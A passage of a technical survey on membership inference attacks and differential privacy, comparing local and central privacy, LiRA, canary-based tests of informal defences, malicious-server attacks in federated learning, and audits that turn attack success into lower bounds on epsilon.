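For central privacy, the trainer used DP-SGD or DP-Adam, which applies the same clipping and noise to Adam, a variant of gradient descent. In the later versions, the noise multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 16. For local privacy, the trainer applied randomised response to every yes/no feature, with an ε of 0.1 to 3 per feature, and then trained normally. For the face images, the trainer added random noise to every pixel instead. Bernau and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the averages.

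### Adapting the attack to randomised records

Under local privacy the classifier never sees a patient's real record, only a randomised copy. The attacker usually has the real record and wants to know whether a copy of it was in the training data. The black-box attack therefore works as follows:

1. The attacker randomises data of their own, with the same method and ε as the target's.
2. The attacker trains shadow models on the randomised copies.
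3. The attacker queries the shadow models with the original records behind those copies, and with records that the models never saw in any form.
4. An attack model learns to tell the two sets of outputs apart, and the attacker applies it to the target's output on the patient's original record.

The white-box attacker knows half of the members. It feeds their original records through the target model and collects the model's output, loss and gradients. This extra access raised average precision by only 3% to 5%.

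In the January 2020 preprint's experiments on faces, the attack did better when it used the randomised photographs the network had trained on than when it used the originals. Only someone who holds the randomised photographs, such as the data collector, can run that version of the attack.

### The ε at which the attack fails

The revised preprint, which used AUC, and the 2021 paper, which used average precision, give the same values for the point where the attack falls to chance:

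| | Local ε, whole record | Central ε |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Purchases | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The central values vary with the number of classes and are only rough thresholds, because they come from a coarse grid of five noise levels. On Purchases, the strongest setting tested was 0.3 to 0.4, and the next was 1.2 to 1.3. The 2021 paper's average precision at every setting is more informative. In these results, Texas has 300 procedures and Purchases has 50 customer groups, and random guessing gives an average precision of 0.50.

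| Noise | Texas, central | Texas, local | Purchases, central | Purchases, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lowest | 0.62 (ε = 260) | 0.52 (ε = 19,146) | 0.58 (ε = 88) | 0.61 (ε = 1,800) |
| Low | 0.54 (ε = 7.4) | 0.52 (ε = 12,764) | 0.56 (ε = 4.1) | 0.58 (ε = 1,200) |
| Medium | 0.51 (ε = 2.1) | 0.51 (ε = 6,382) | 0.54 (ε = 1.8) | 0.54 (ε = 600) |
| High | 0.50 (ε = 1.1) | 0.50 (ε = 3,191) | 0.53 (ε = 1.2) | 0.53 (ε = 300) |
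| Highest | 0.50 (ε = 0.3) | 0.50 (ε = 638) | 0.50 (ε = 0.4) | 0.51 (ε = 60) |

On the Texas dataset, the local classifier at ε = 6,382 and the central classifier at ε = 2.1 both scored 0.51, so the published pairing of local ε = 6,382 with central ε = 0.3 exaggerates the gap. The ratio of local to central ε at equal scores also varies. On Purchases, a score of 0.58 corresponds to a local ε of 1,200 and a central ε of 88, a ratio of about 14, while at a score of 0.54 the ratio is about 330.

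The thresholds also changed between versions. In the January 2020 preprint, the attack on the Texas classifiers already failed at a central ε of 4.3, while local privacy nearly stopped it only at an ε of 638. The preprint found that randomised response could not match DP-SGD on these data, whereas the later version gives the opposite impression. The attack, the score and the training all changed between versions, so their thresholds can't be compared.

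### Why the local ε is so large

At an ε of 1 per feature, each Texas feature reaches the trainer unchanged 73% of the time, but the ε for the whole record is the sum over all 6,382 features, or 6,382. That sum excludes the procedure that the classifier learns to predict. If the procedure reaches the trainer without randomisation, the whole record has no finite ε.

Part of the gap arises because Bernau and colleagues used Rényi accounting for the central ε and plain addition for the local one. In the Purchases runs at 0.1 per feature, each reported feature is right 52.5% of the time. A correct report multiplies the odds in favour of the true record by $e^{0.1}$, and a wrong one divides them by the same factor. Plain addition gives a total ε of 60 to cover the case where all 600 features are right at once, which will practically never happen. On average the logarithm of the odds rises by 3,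 with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the guarantee allows a δ of 10⁻⁵, as the central one does, the total ε is about 13. The same calculation for the Texas records at ε = 6,382 gives about 3,250, which is still useless as a guarantee.

The two numbers also describe different releases. The local ε limits what someone can learn from a patient's randomised record, but the attacker in these experiments sees only a classifier trained on thousands of such records. The classifier's ε could be much smaller, but Bernau and colleagues did not calculate it. One known way to get a smaller ε is to have a trusted party shuffle the reports so that nobody knows who sent which, which they leave to future work.

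### Where each method did better

On Texas, the two methods gave similar combinations of test accuracy and attack success. When the attack reached chance, φ (the ratio of the attack's relative loss to the classifier's) was about 1.5 for both, so both classifiers were poor, having lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Central privacy offered more choice in the settings where a hospital might use the model, because even the lightest local noise reduced the attack almost to chance, while central noise also produced classifiers with intermediate attack success.

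On Purchases the methods were again close, with local privacy strictly better for 10 and 20 customer groups.

Central privacy was clearly better than local privacy on the face images. With 50 people to recognise, it leaked less at the same accuracy. When the attack did no better than chance, φ was about 1.5 for central privacy and 1.1 for local, so the locally private network had lost about nine tenths of its accuracy advantage over always naming the most photographed person. Under heavy noise, both networks fell to that baseline.

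Local differential privacy did better than central on Skewed Purchases, but this is weak evidence in its favour. A feature that doesn't mark the customer's group is "yes" 20% of the time in the training records and 50% of the time in the test records. Randomised response moves the share of "yes" values towards 50% for every feature, so the noise happened to make the training data more like the test data, and this kept accuracy up.

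The attack scores on these data don't really measure membership either, because the training and test records differ. A training record has about 156 "yes" features and a test record about 318, so an attacker can tell them apart by counting, without using the classifier. With 10 customer groups, average precision was still 0.97 at a central ε of 0.4. If members and non-members came from the same population, no attack's precision could exceed about 60% at that ε.

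Bernau's thesis repeated the comparison in federated learning with four data owners. Central privacy was strictly better on Texas, where φ reached 2 at an ε of about 59, against at most 1.25 for local privacy. Even without noise, federated training leaked somewhat less than ordinary training. On the faces, the attack's average precision was about 0.75, against about 0.9 for ordinary training. The thesis suggests that averaging the owners' weights reduces overfitting.

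### Whether similar attack scores mean similar risk

The evidence supports the conclusion that this attack, run on the finished classifier, usually does about as well against local as against central differential privacy at the same accuracy. For several reasons, this does not establish that the two methods carry equal risk.

The two settings differ first in their guarantees. At a central ε of 0.3, no attack can have a membership advantage above 0.15 (apart from δ). At a local ε of 6,382, the formula does not rule out a perfect attack, so the only evidence that the classifier is safe is that the attacks tried so far have failed. A better attack might change the local result a lot.

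The scores are also averages, so they can be low even when a few people are exposed. An attacker who could identify 50 of the 10,000 Texas members with certainty and guessed at random for everyone else would have an average precision of 0.51, the same as the local classifier's score at ε = 6,382. The study does not report results for individual records.

### What each guarantee protects

The local and central guarantees sometimes cover different things. In the graph experiment, the local method randomised each entry in a table of who had worked with whom, so the ε for one entry applies to whether two particular researchers collaborated. Bernau and colleagues multiplied this ε by 2,000, the largest number of links that one researcher could have, and the resulting total covers at most one person's links. DP-Adam treated the whole graph as one record. A graph of 2,000 researchers has about two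 million possible links, so a local guarantee for the whole graph would have an ε about a thousand times the reported total.

The results fit this difference. Without privacy, the network had a test accuracy of 65% and the attack had a precision of about 60%. Central noise reduced the precision to about 50% at ε = 2.6. Local noise never reduced it to chance, even at ε = 0.1 per entry, where accuracy had fallen sharply. An average graph has 2,458 links, and an attacker who asks whether the graph was in the training data can use all of them together. Bernau and colleagues attribute the attack's success under local noise to the weakness of link-level protection. The experiment provides little evidence about local privacy for whole records.

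The ε values for the faces have a similar problem. The pixel noise protects against a change of up to 250 of the 62,500 pixels in a photograph. The papers multiply the stated ε by 62,500 to get the value for a whole photograph, but their own noise formula implies a factor of only 250. The 2021 paper's threshold for the faces, a local ε of 6,250, is best ignored, because it would mean a stated value of 0.1, while the paper's plots run from 1 to 10,000.

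Central differential privacy protected each photograph separately, although one person in the data has 530 of them. Under group privacy, which multiplies ε by the number of records a person has, an ε of 1.7 per photograph becomes about 900 for that person.

### Protection from the data collector

In all the attacks above, the attacker sees only the classifier, so they don't test whether data is protected from whoever collects it, which is the main purpose of local privacy.

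Suppose a thief steals the randomised Texas records, without names, at ε = 6,382. The thief also has the true records of 10,000 patients from another source and wants to know which of them produced a given randomised record. If a wrong candidate's record differs from the right one in 100 places, the randomised record agrees with the right candidate in about 73 of those places, and it matches the wrong candidate better less than once in a million tries. If every wrong candidate differs in at least 100 places, the thief picks the right patient more than 99% of the time. By comparison, the attack on the classifier trained on the same data scored 0.51.

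Individual answers keep some protection at this setting. If 2% of patients have a diagnosis, a reported "yes" raises the probability that its sender has it to only about 5%. Matching is also much harder on Purchases at ε = 60, where the same comparison over 100 places would be right about 69% of the time.

*When differential privacy meets NLP* (2021) reaches a similar position from the definition. It argues that ordinary membership inference doesn't suit local privacy, because there is no central database and the guarantee limits what anyone can infer from the released item itself, whatever happens to it later. A result by Lowy and colleagues helps explain why the collector is such a strong attacker. Their weaker notion of privacy takes into account an attacker's uncertainty about the other records, and it becomes identical to local differential privacy when the dataset has only one record.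 This matches the situation of a collector who reads the reports one at a time and so has no other records to be uncertain about.

### Attacks by a dishonest server

In federated learning the server that coordinates training takes the collector's place, and it can cheat. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, built an attack in which the server plants a detector for one person's record inside the model:

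1. The server takes the target record and randomises it many times, with the same method and ε as the clients.
2. It trains a small piece of network so that one chosen neuron fires on these copies and stays silent on other records.
3. It puts that piece into the shared model and sends the model to a client.
4. The client randomises its own records, computes the gradients on them and returns the result.
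5. A neuron that stays silent has a gradient of zero. If the chosen neuron's gradient is not zero, the server concludes that the client holds the target record.

The attack takes one round of training. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on face photographs (CelebA), ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with noise added to the 512 numbers that a pre-trained network computes from each image. They ran 10,000 trials, with batches of 20 to 100 images.

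| Local ε | Attack accuracy | The classifier's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | | Severely damaged |
| 3 to 4 | At least 58% to 67%, depending on the dataset | |
| 5 and above | At least 77% | Acceptable |
| 9 and above | About 99% | Acceptable |

In Bernau and colleagues' experiments, a local ε of 6,382 was enough to defeat the attack on the finished classifier, whereas here an ε of 9 barely hinders the attacker. The results differ because the attacker here is the server, which sees gradients from a small batch, computed on a model it designed for the attack.

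The attack requires the server to deviate from the protocol by planting weights in the model, and on ImageNet at ε = 4 or below it wrongly flagged at least half of the non-members as members. But the planted weights are hard to spot because they look much like ordinary ones, and clients often rely on the server to choose ε.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, removed the training step and proved how well such an attack must do. The server writes the weights by hand, so that the neuron fires only when an input lies within a small distance of the target. If $P$ is the probability that randomisation moves a record out of its own small neighbourhood, $n$ the batch size and $k$ the number of possible randomised records, then

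$$1 - \frac{n + k - 1}{k - 1}\,P \;\le\; \text{advantage} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The upper limit is the general one for differential privacy. The lower limit is unusual because it guarantees the attacker a minimum level of success. As an example, suppose a record has ten possible values, the batch size is ten, and the randomiser keeps the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+9)$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine. At ε = 5, $P$ is 0.057, so attack accuracy must lie between 94% and 99.3%. At ε = 2, the lower limit is below zero, so it no longer guarantees any attack success.

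In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack approached 100% accuracy as ε neared 6. With one of the four local methods on CIFAR-10, the classifier lost at least 20% of its accuracy when the attack was held below 80%. A second attack, on vision transformers, approached 100% from ε = 3, which is above the 95% limit that ε = 3 sets for a whole record. The reason is probably again the unit of protection, since these networks cut an image into patches (49 in the smaller model) and the noise protects each patch separately. An ε of 3 per patch can add up to 147 for the image.

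Clients could defend themselves by running DP-SGD on their own records, so that the server receives only noisy updates. Each client is the trusted holder of its own data, so this is central privacy within each client. De Carvalho Bertoli describes adding noise to the updates as a common approach. The 2023 paper doubted this defence, partly because DP-SGD could not train a good CIFAR-10 classifier at the time, but that objection has weakened as DP-SGD has improved. It also warned that a server could average out the noise over many rounds. Privacy accounting that covers every round includes this leakage in the total ε, although the resulting accuracy may be too low for clients with few records.

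### Testing local methods directly

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) tested Count Mean Sketch, a local method used by Apple, against an attacker who sees each user's randomised reports. It found only two earlier papers that had tested a local method's privacy empirically, and one of those had attacked totals over many users.

Auditing, which estimates a lower bound on the true ε, is comparatively easy for local methods. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that a local algorithm handles every record separately, so a single run over many records works like many independent experiments. Training a classifier mixes the records, so one run is much less informative.

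A low audit result, like a failed attack, does not prove that a method leaks little. *KV-Auditor* (2025) tested locally private methods for collecting key-value pairs. In one interactive protocol with a theoretical ε of 0.1, the audit could show an ε of only 0.0096 in the first round and 0.0071 in the fifth. The protocol may leak that little, or the audit may have missed most of the leakage.

The stated privacy guarantee is sometimes wrong. *When differential privacy meets NLP* examined ADePT, a system that rewrites sentences to make them locally private. ADePT's clipping did not match the type of noise it added, so its output leaked more than the stated ε allowed. An attack on a classifier trained on the rewritten sentences could easily have failed despite this error, leaving it unnoticed.

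## Attacks on the most exposed records

Most of the attack scores so far are averages over thousands of ordinary records, and these averages can be low even when an attacker could identify a few people almost with certainty. Finding those people takes an attack calibrated to each record, such as the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. Later tests of the most exposed records build on LiRA.

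### How LiRA works

The loss attack applies one threshold to every record, but a low loss is stronger evidence of membership for some records than for others. A network recognises an ordinary photograph of a truck whether or not it trained on that photograph, so a low loss there is weak evidence. If a photograph of people was mislabelled "truck" and the network confidently predicts that label, it almost certainly trained on the photograph with that label.

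LiRA therefore estimates how the target model would treat each record in both cases:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data like the target's. Half of the samples contain the record and half do not. One set of shadow models can serve for every record, since each record falls into a random half of the samples. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most datasets.
2. The attacker reads off the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's label, and converts it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
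3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\mathrm{in}}, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\mathrm{out}}, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{out}})}.$$

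5. The attacker flags the record if Λ is above a threshold, which is set high enough that false alarms are rare.

In a hypothetical example, a strange image's value averages 0 across models trained without it and 4 across models trained with it. A typical image's value averages 6 without it and 6.5 with it. All the standard deviations are 1. The target model gives the strange image a value of 3.5 (a probability of 97%) and the typical image a value of 7 (99.9%). An attack that uses a single confidence threshold would treat the typical image as the likelier member, but LiRA gives the strange image a likelihood ratio of about 400 and the typical image only 1.5.

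The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test has a higher true positive rate at a given FPR than the likelihood ratio test. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes that the number is normally distributed. The assumption is useful at low FPRs because a fitted curve extends further into the tail than the observed values do. An attacker who only counted how many of 128 shadow models trained without the record gave a higher value could not target an FPR below 1/128, or about 0.8%.

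On CIFAR-10, giving each image its own threshold raised the loss attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from zero to 1.7%. Adding the conversion in step 2 and the fitted curves raised it to 5.6%, and also querying shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, the full attack reached 27.6%.

The attacker needs little inside knowledge. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target model's, and only slightly worse when the attacker guessed a similar but wrong network design. It was weaker when the shadow data came from a different source. The offline version takes less compute and uses no models trained with the record. It measures only how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower in relative terms than the full attack's with the same number of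 shadow models.

### Which records stand out

Carlini and colleagues inserted 1,000 unusual images at a time into CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between the two curves for each. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It was larger for correctly labelled images from another collection, larger again for images of unrelated objects with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with deliberately wrong labels. The nearest equivalent to a mislabelled image among hospital records would be the record of a patient whose procedure was miscoded.

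Aerni and colleagues measured the exposure of every CIFAR-10 training image separately, using 20,000 networks trained without any defence, each on a random half of the images. They ran LiRA with 64 of the networks as shadow models and the rest as targets. An image's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of networks trained on it for which the attack correctly flagged it as a training member, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other networks for which the attack wrongly flagged it. They set a separate threshold for each image to keep its FPR at or below 0.1%.

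The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%, while the TPR over the whole dataset was about 4% for the same networks and FPR. The images at the top of the ranking were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings). Exposure fell quickly further down the ranking, and the 500 most exposed images together had a TPR of 63%.

The "name and shame" defence passes a dataset-wide test but fails completely when privacy is measured record by record. For the one person it exposes, the attack's true positive rate is 100% at a false positive rate of zero.

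### Testing a defence on planted records

Training 20,000 networks for every defence is out of the question, particularly since many defences slow training down. Aerni and colleagues instead plant 500 canaries, records chosen to be about as exposed as the worst-off real record:

1. They keep 49,500 CIFAR-10 images in every training set and replace the other 500 with canaries.
2. They train 64 models, and each canary goes into a random half of them.
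3. Each model in turn is the target, with the other 63 as the attacker's shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, about 16,000 of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms.
4. They adapt the attack and the canaries to the defence, and compare the defence with DP-SGD models of similar accuracy.

The canaries must not resemble each other. If an attacker planted 500 pictures of boats on land, the network would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. Images with random wrong labels avoid this, because the network can fit them only by memorising each one. For networks without a defence, attacks on these canaries gave results close to those for the most exposed real image.

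The study tested five informal defences, meaning defences with no privacy proof:

- HAMP discourages overconfidence during training and then replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that preserve only the order of the classes. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and recorded which of 18 altered copies of an image the model classified correctly.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
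- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each record's label from the models that never saw that record. The weak point is near-duplicates. A wrong label can pass from a record to its near-duplicate, and from there into the final model. The canaries were therefore mislabelled images with a duplicate.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images.
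- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so a wrong label leaves no trace there. The canaries were photographs from ImageNet, and the attack checked how similarly the network represented two altered copies of the same image. This attack needs access to part of the network itself.

| Defence | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries | Formal ε |
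|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% | none |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% | none |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% | none |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% | none |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% | none |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% | none |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% | none |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | about 3,600 |
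| DP-SGD | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% | about 180 million |
| DP-SGD | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% | about 1.1 billion |

Ranking the defences by leakage on ordinary images gives almost no indication of how they rank on canaries. Data-free distillation is the best of the informal defences on ordinary images but the second worst on canaries. DP-SGD, at 88% accuracy, leaked about a tenth as much on canaries as HAMP, the best informal defence on those records, at practically the same accuracy.

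The case for DP-SGD is weaker at higher accuracy. Raising its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate and had a lower TPR of 52.7%, but that figure understates its leakage because the attack works only when a canary's duplicate is also in the training set, which happened half the time. When Aerni and colleagues put mislabelled duplicates in every training set, the TPR was 99.7%. They suspect that no defence can protect such records at very high accuracy without public data, since a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

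Even the two better DP-SGD models are not safe for someone whose record is as conspicuous as a canary. If 1% of such candidates are members, about 21% of those the attack flags as members are correctly identified for the model with 88% accuracy, and about half for the model with 91% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tested only one dataset, and they attacked the final DP-SGD models with standard LiRA because they knew of no better attack in that setting.

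### Why an empty guarantee can still protect

Differential privacy guarantees essentially nothing with ε above 3,000, but it can still weaken attacks in practice. Before Aerni and colleagues observed this, Carlini and colleagues had trained small CIFAR-10 networks with a noise multiplier of 0.2, and one of them was 77.1% accurate, against 78.5% with clipping alone. Clipping alone weakened LiRA a good deal, and adding this small amount of noise with a fairly high clipping limit reduced the attack to chance. Those scores covered the whole dataset, and the canary results indicate that the attack probably did better than chance on the most vulnerable images.

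Loose accounting is only a small part of the explanation. In the 91% run, σ was 0.00625 and training lasted 16 passes through the data, so each record appeared in about 16 batches and hardly ever in more than 40. Each appearance adds about $1/(2\sigma^2)$ = 12,800 to the privacy loss. By this rough calculation, the true ε is at most about half a million, not 180 million. A bound of half a million still gives no meaningful guarantee, so the protection must come from something that ε does not measure.

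The most likely reason LiRA does worse than the formal guarantee allows is that it sees so little of training. In DP-SGD with σ = 0.2 on a network with a million weights, the noise vector in each update is about 200 times as long as the largest contribution a single record can make. But an attacker who sees the update and knows which direction the record pushes in can ignore the noise in all the other directions. Along that one direction, the record's push can be five standard deviations of the noise, which is easy to detect. The formal guarantee has to cover this attacker, whereas LiRA gets only the finished model's confidence on the record, after thousands of later updates have changed the weights.

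*The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) estimates the privacy leakage to an attacker who sees only the final model. It treats the loss as linear in the weights, an approximation that matches how well the best membership attacks do in practice. In practical settings, the estimate was higher than the leakage any existing attack had achieved. In some contrived cases it was lower than the true leakage, so it predicts what attacks will find but is not an upper bound.

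Another explanation, from Lowy and colleagues, is that the attacker is uncertain about the other records. Their definition, practical membership privacy, covers an attacker who knows only the pool from which the trainer drew the records. In one simulation, they turned two records in a pool of 12 into extreme outliers by multiplying them by 100, then used the exponential mechanism to pick one of 32 options based on six records from the pool. Against an attacker who knew the other five records, ε was 10. Against an attacker who knew only the pool, the effective ε was 0.123, which limits attack accuracy to about 53%. The outliers helped the informed attacker far more than the uninformed one, who couldn't tell whether another outlier had caused the result.

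The attacker's uncertainty about the other training data probably isn't what protected the canaries. Aerni and colleagues trained the shadow models on the same 49,500 non-canary images as the target model, so their attacker was uncertain only about the other canaries, and DP-SGD still protected them. They also found that knowing these images made almost no difference to LiRA on undefended networks. Uncertainty may well protect people in simpler releases, such as those in the small simulations of Lowy and colleagues, but explain little about neural networks.

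The attacker's uncertainty about who else is in the data is also a poor safeguard, because every later release about the same people can reduce it. Differential privacy has a rule for adding up the privacy losses from several releases, but practical membership privacy has no equivalent. Lowy and colleagues present practical membership privacy as a way to understand large ε values, not as a replacement for differential privacy.

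### Why a failed attack promises little

*Stolen Memories* (2019) ran an attack with access to the model's weights against DP-SGD models at several values of ε, and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reported more reassuring results. It ran four attacks, including the one by Carlini and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 models trained at ε from 0.1 to 8, and every AUC was close to 50%. But those attacks used only the models' outputs, and AUC is an average that can hide leakage from the most exposed records. The paper also notes that stronger or white-box attacks might give a different result.

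Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that audits of DP-SGD have already demonstrated leakage within about 30% of the theoretical ε in a broad range of settings. In some of them, the attacker sees only the final model and has planted only an image in the training data. Attacks can therefore come close to the formal limit, and someone who chooses an ε of 3,600 is betting that the conditions of those audits will never apply to the model they release.

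Modi and colleagues also give an example of how low measured leakage can mislead. Their defence scores each training record with the partly trained private model and drops the outliers. The formal ε stays the same and accuracy barely changes, but a wide range of audits finds almost no leakage. They suggest that either the filtered training really is more private than the theory predicts or the existing tests miss some of the leakage. They call measured leakage a "moving target" because any new attack can raise it.

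The filter also disadvantages people with unusual records, because it protects them largely by keeping the model from learning from their data. Modi and colleagues found only mild harm to minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records, so this finding may not apply to patients with very rare diseases.

A defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. *Robust Privacy* argues that DP-SGD noise does not directly suppress model inversion, which exploits the relation between a model's inputs and outputs and can work even if the model has not memorised anyone's data.

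### The 2026 re-examination of LiRA

Aerni and colleagues study how badly a defence can fail its most vulnerable record when the tester has every advantage. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues instead study how much an outsider could reliably learn about members of a well-built model's training set. They removed several of the advantages that LiRA usually has in experiments and found that the attack became much weaker.

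Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues first trained the target models better. Carlini and colleagues had already seen that two CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ a hundredfold in exposure. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that the loss ratio, the model's average loss on test data divided by its average loss on training data, predicts exposure better. Across 41 configurations, exposure to LiRA rose steadily with this ratio, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less exposed. A defender can compute the ratio without running any attack.

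The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker uses shadow models to set a threshold with a target FPR of 0.001%, and 1% of the candidates are assumed to be members.

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision at a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 67% |
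| Same measures, pre-trained on ImageNet | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 49% |

Realistic thresholds and rare members did little to weaken the attack on the overfitted model, where about 95% of the records it flagged were still members. The attack weakened when these conditions were combined with better training. Against the pre-trained models, it flagged only about 21 of 25,000 members on average, and its precision varied enormously from one target to the next. On a set of traffic sign photographs, which the models classified with nearly 99% accuracy, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.3% without any extra measures and practically at chance with pre-training.

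None of these figures comes from canaries, so they are limited evidence about the most exposed record. A model can have a low dataset-wide TPR, such as 2.7% rather than 10.3%, and still expose some records. RelaxLoss had a TPR of 2.2% across the dataset but 74.1% on its canaries. At 74.1%, a flag on such a record would be right about 88% of the time even if only 1% of the candidates were members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues might or might not have found the same thing in their regularised models. They also tested no DP-SGD models, so their suggestion that differential privacy may be unnecessary when a model generalises well is untested for exposed individuals.

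### Whether the same people are exposed every time

In their re-examination, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also tested whether LiRA keeps finding the same records. They repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds and training 256 models each time. They counted an image as vulnerable in a run if the attack correctly flagged it in at least one of those models. At an FPR of 0.001%, the lists of vulnerable images from any two runs had about half of their combined images in common. Over all 12 runs, 4,833 images appeared on at least one list and only 367 on every list. At a looser FPR of 0.1%, 18,132 images appeared on at least one list and 2,748 on every list.

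LiRA's ranking of the images was steadier. The rank correlation over all the images averaged 0.83 across pairs of runs. Two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed images on average, and most images that dropped out of the top 500 landed only slightly below it. Much of the turnover therefore comes from small changes among images close to the cutoff.

This can be consistent with the image detected in 99.9% of the networks trained on it, because that image was the most exposed of 50,000, the networks had no defence, and exposure fell quickly among the images ranked below it. The repeated runs seem to have used the better-regularised training, where even the nine most exposed images differed from run to run. When a model overfits, a few records seem to be exposed almost regardless of chance, while for many others exposure depends on the particular training run.

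For a hospital, the instability matters mainly if it wants to find the exposed patients with one test run and protect only them. A single list would miss many of the patients who might be exposed in the next training run, and a longer list taken from the ranking would do better. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues note that the instability does not mean a particular released model carries no risk. An attacker needs only the model that the hospital published, and the patients exposed in that model remain exposed.

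## Audits that turn attack results into a bound on epsilon

A privacy audit converts an attack's success rate into a lower bound on ε. Differential privacy limits how low an attacker's error rates can be at a given ε, so if an auditor measures error rates lower than ε = 3 permits, the true ε must be above 3. The privacy accountant used in training gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, better accounting cannot lower the reported ε much further. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is an error in the training code or the proof.

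### From error counts to a bound

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out the procedure that most later audits follow:

1. The auditor picks a dataset and a canary.
2. The auditor trains many models without the canary and many with it, drawing fresh noise each time.
3. The auditor scores every model, for instance by its loss on the canary, and answers "canary present" when the score passes a threshold.
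4. The auditor counts the false positives among the models without the canary and the false negatives among the models with it.
5. The auditor replaces each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, because a finite number of models may make the attack look better than it is.
6. The auditor finds the smallest ε that permits error rates as low as these limits.

For step 5, most auditors use the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true rate that would still produce so few errors with a probability of, say, 2.5%. If each of the two limits holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Call the limits $a$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the false negative rate. Turning the two inequalities of differential privacy around gives

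$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-a-\delta}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-b-\delta}{a}\right\}.$$

Suppose the true ε is 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the training is a Gaussian mechanism (so μ = 1.67), and the auditor trains 1,000 models with the target example and 1,000 without it. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the best possible attack produces about 200 false positives and 200 false negatives. The upper confidence limit on each error rate is then 22.6%, and the formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.774/0.226), or about 1.2. Even with unlimited models, the bound would be only ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, which is about a sixth of the true ε.

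The formula is this weak because it allows for any mechanism, including randomised response with ε = 1.4, which would produce exactly these error rates. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, instead use the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the limits give

$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-a) - \Phi^{-1}(b),$$

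which the auditor converts into ε at the end. In the example μ is at least 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50, and ε is at least 7.1.

The threshold matters too. A strict one might flag none of the 1,000 models without the canary and 92 of the 1,000 with it.

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Bound through (ε, δ) | Bound through μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 200 | 200 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Strict | 0 | 908 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

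The number of models trained also limits how large an ε an audit can show. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on each of two datasets and required 99% confidence, so even a flawless attack could show only ε ≥ 4.54. With 1,000 models per dataset and 95% confidence, the limit is 5.6. Auditing through μ takes far fewer observations. In one test with a worst-case dataset, Nasr and colleagues got a tight bound from 1,000 observations, where the (ε, δ) formula needed 100 million.

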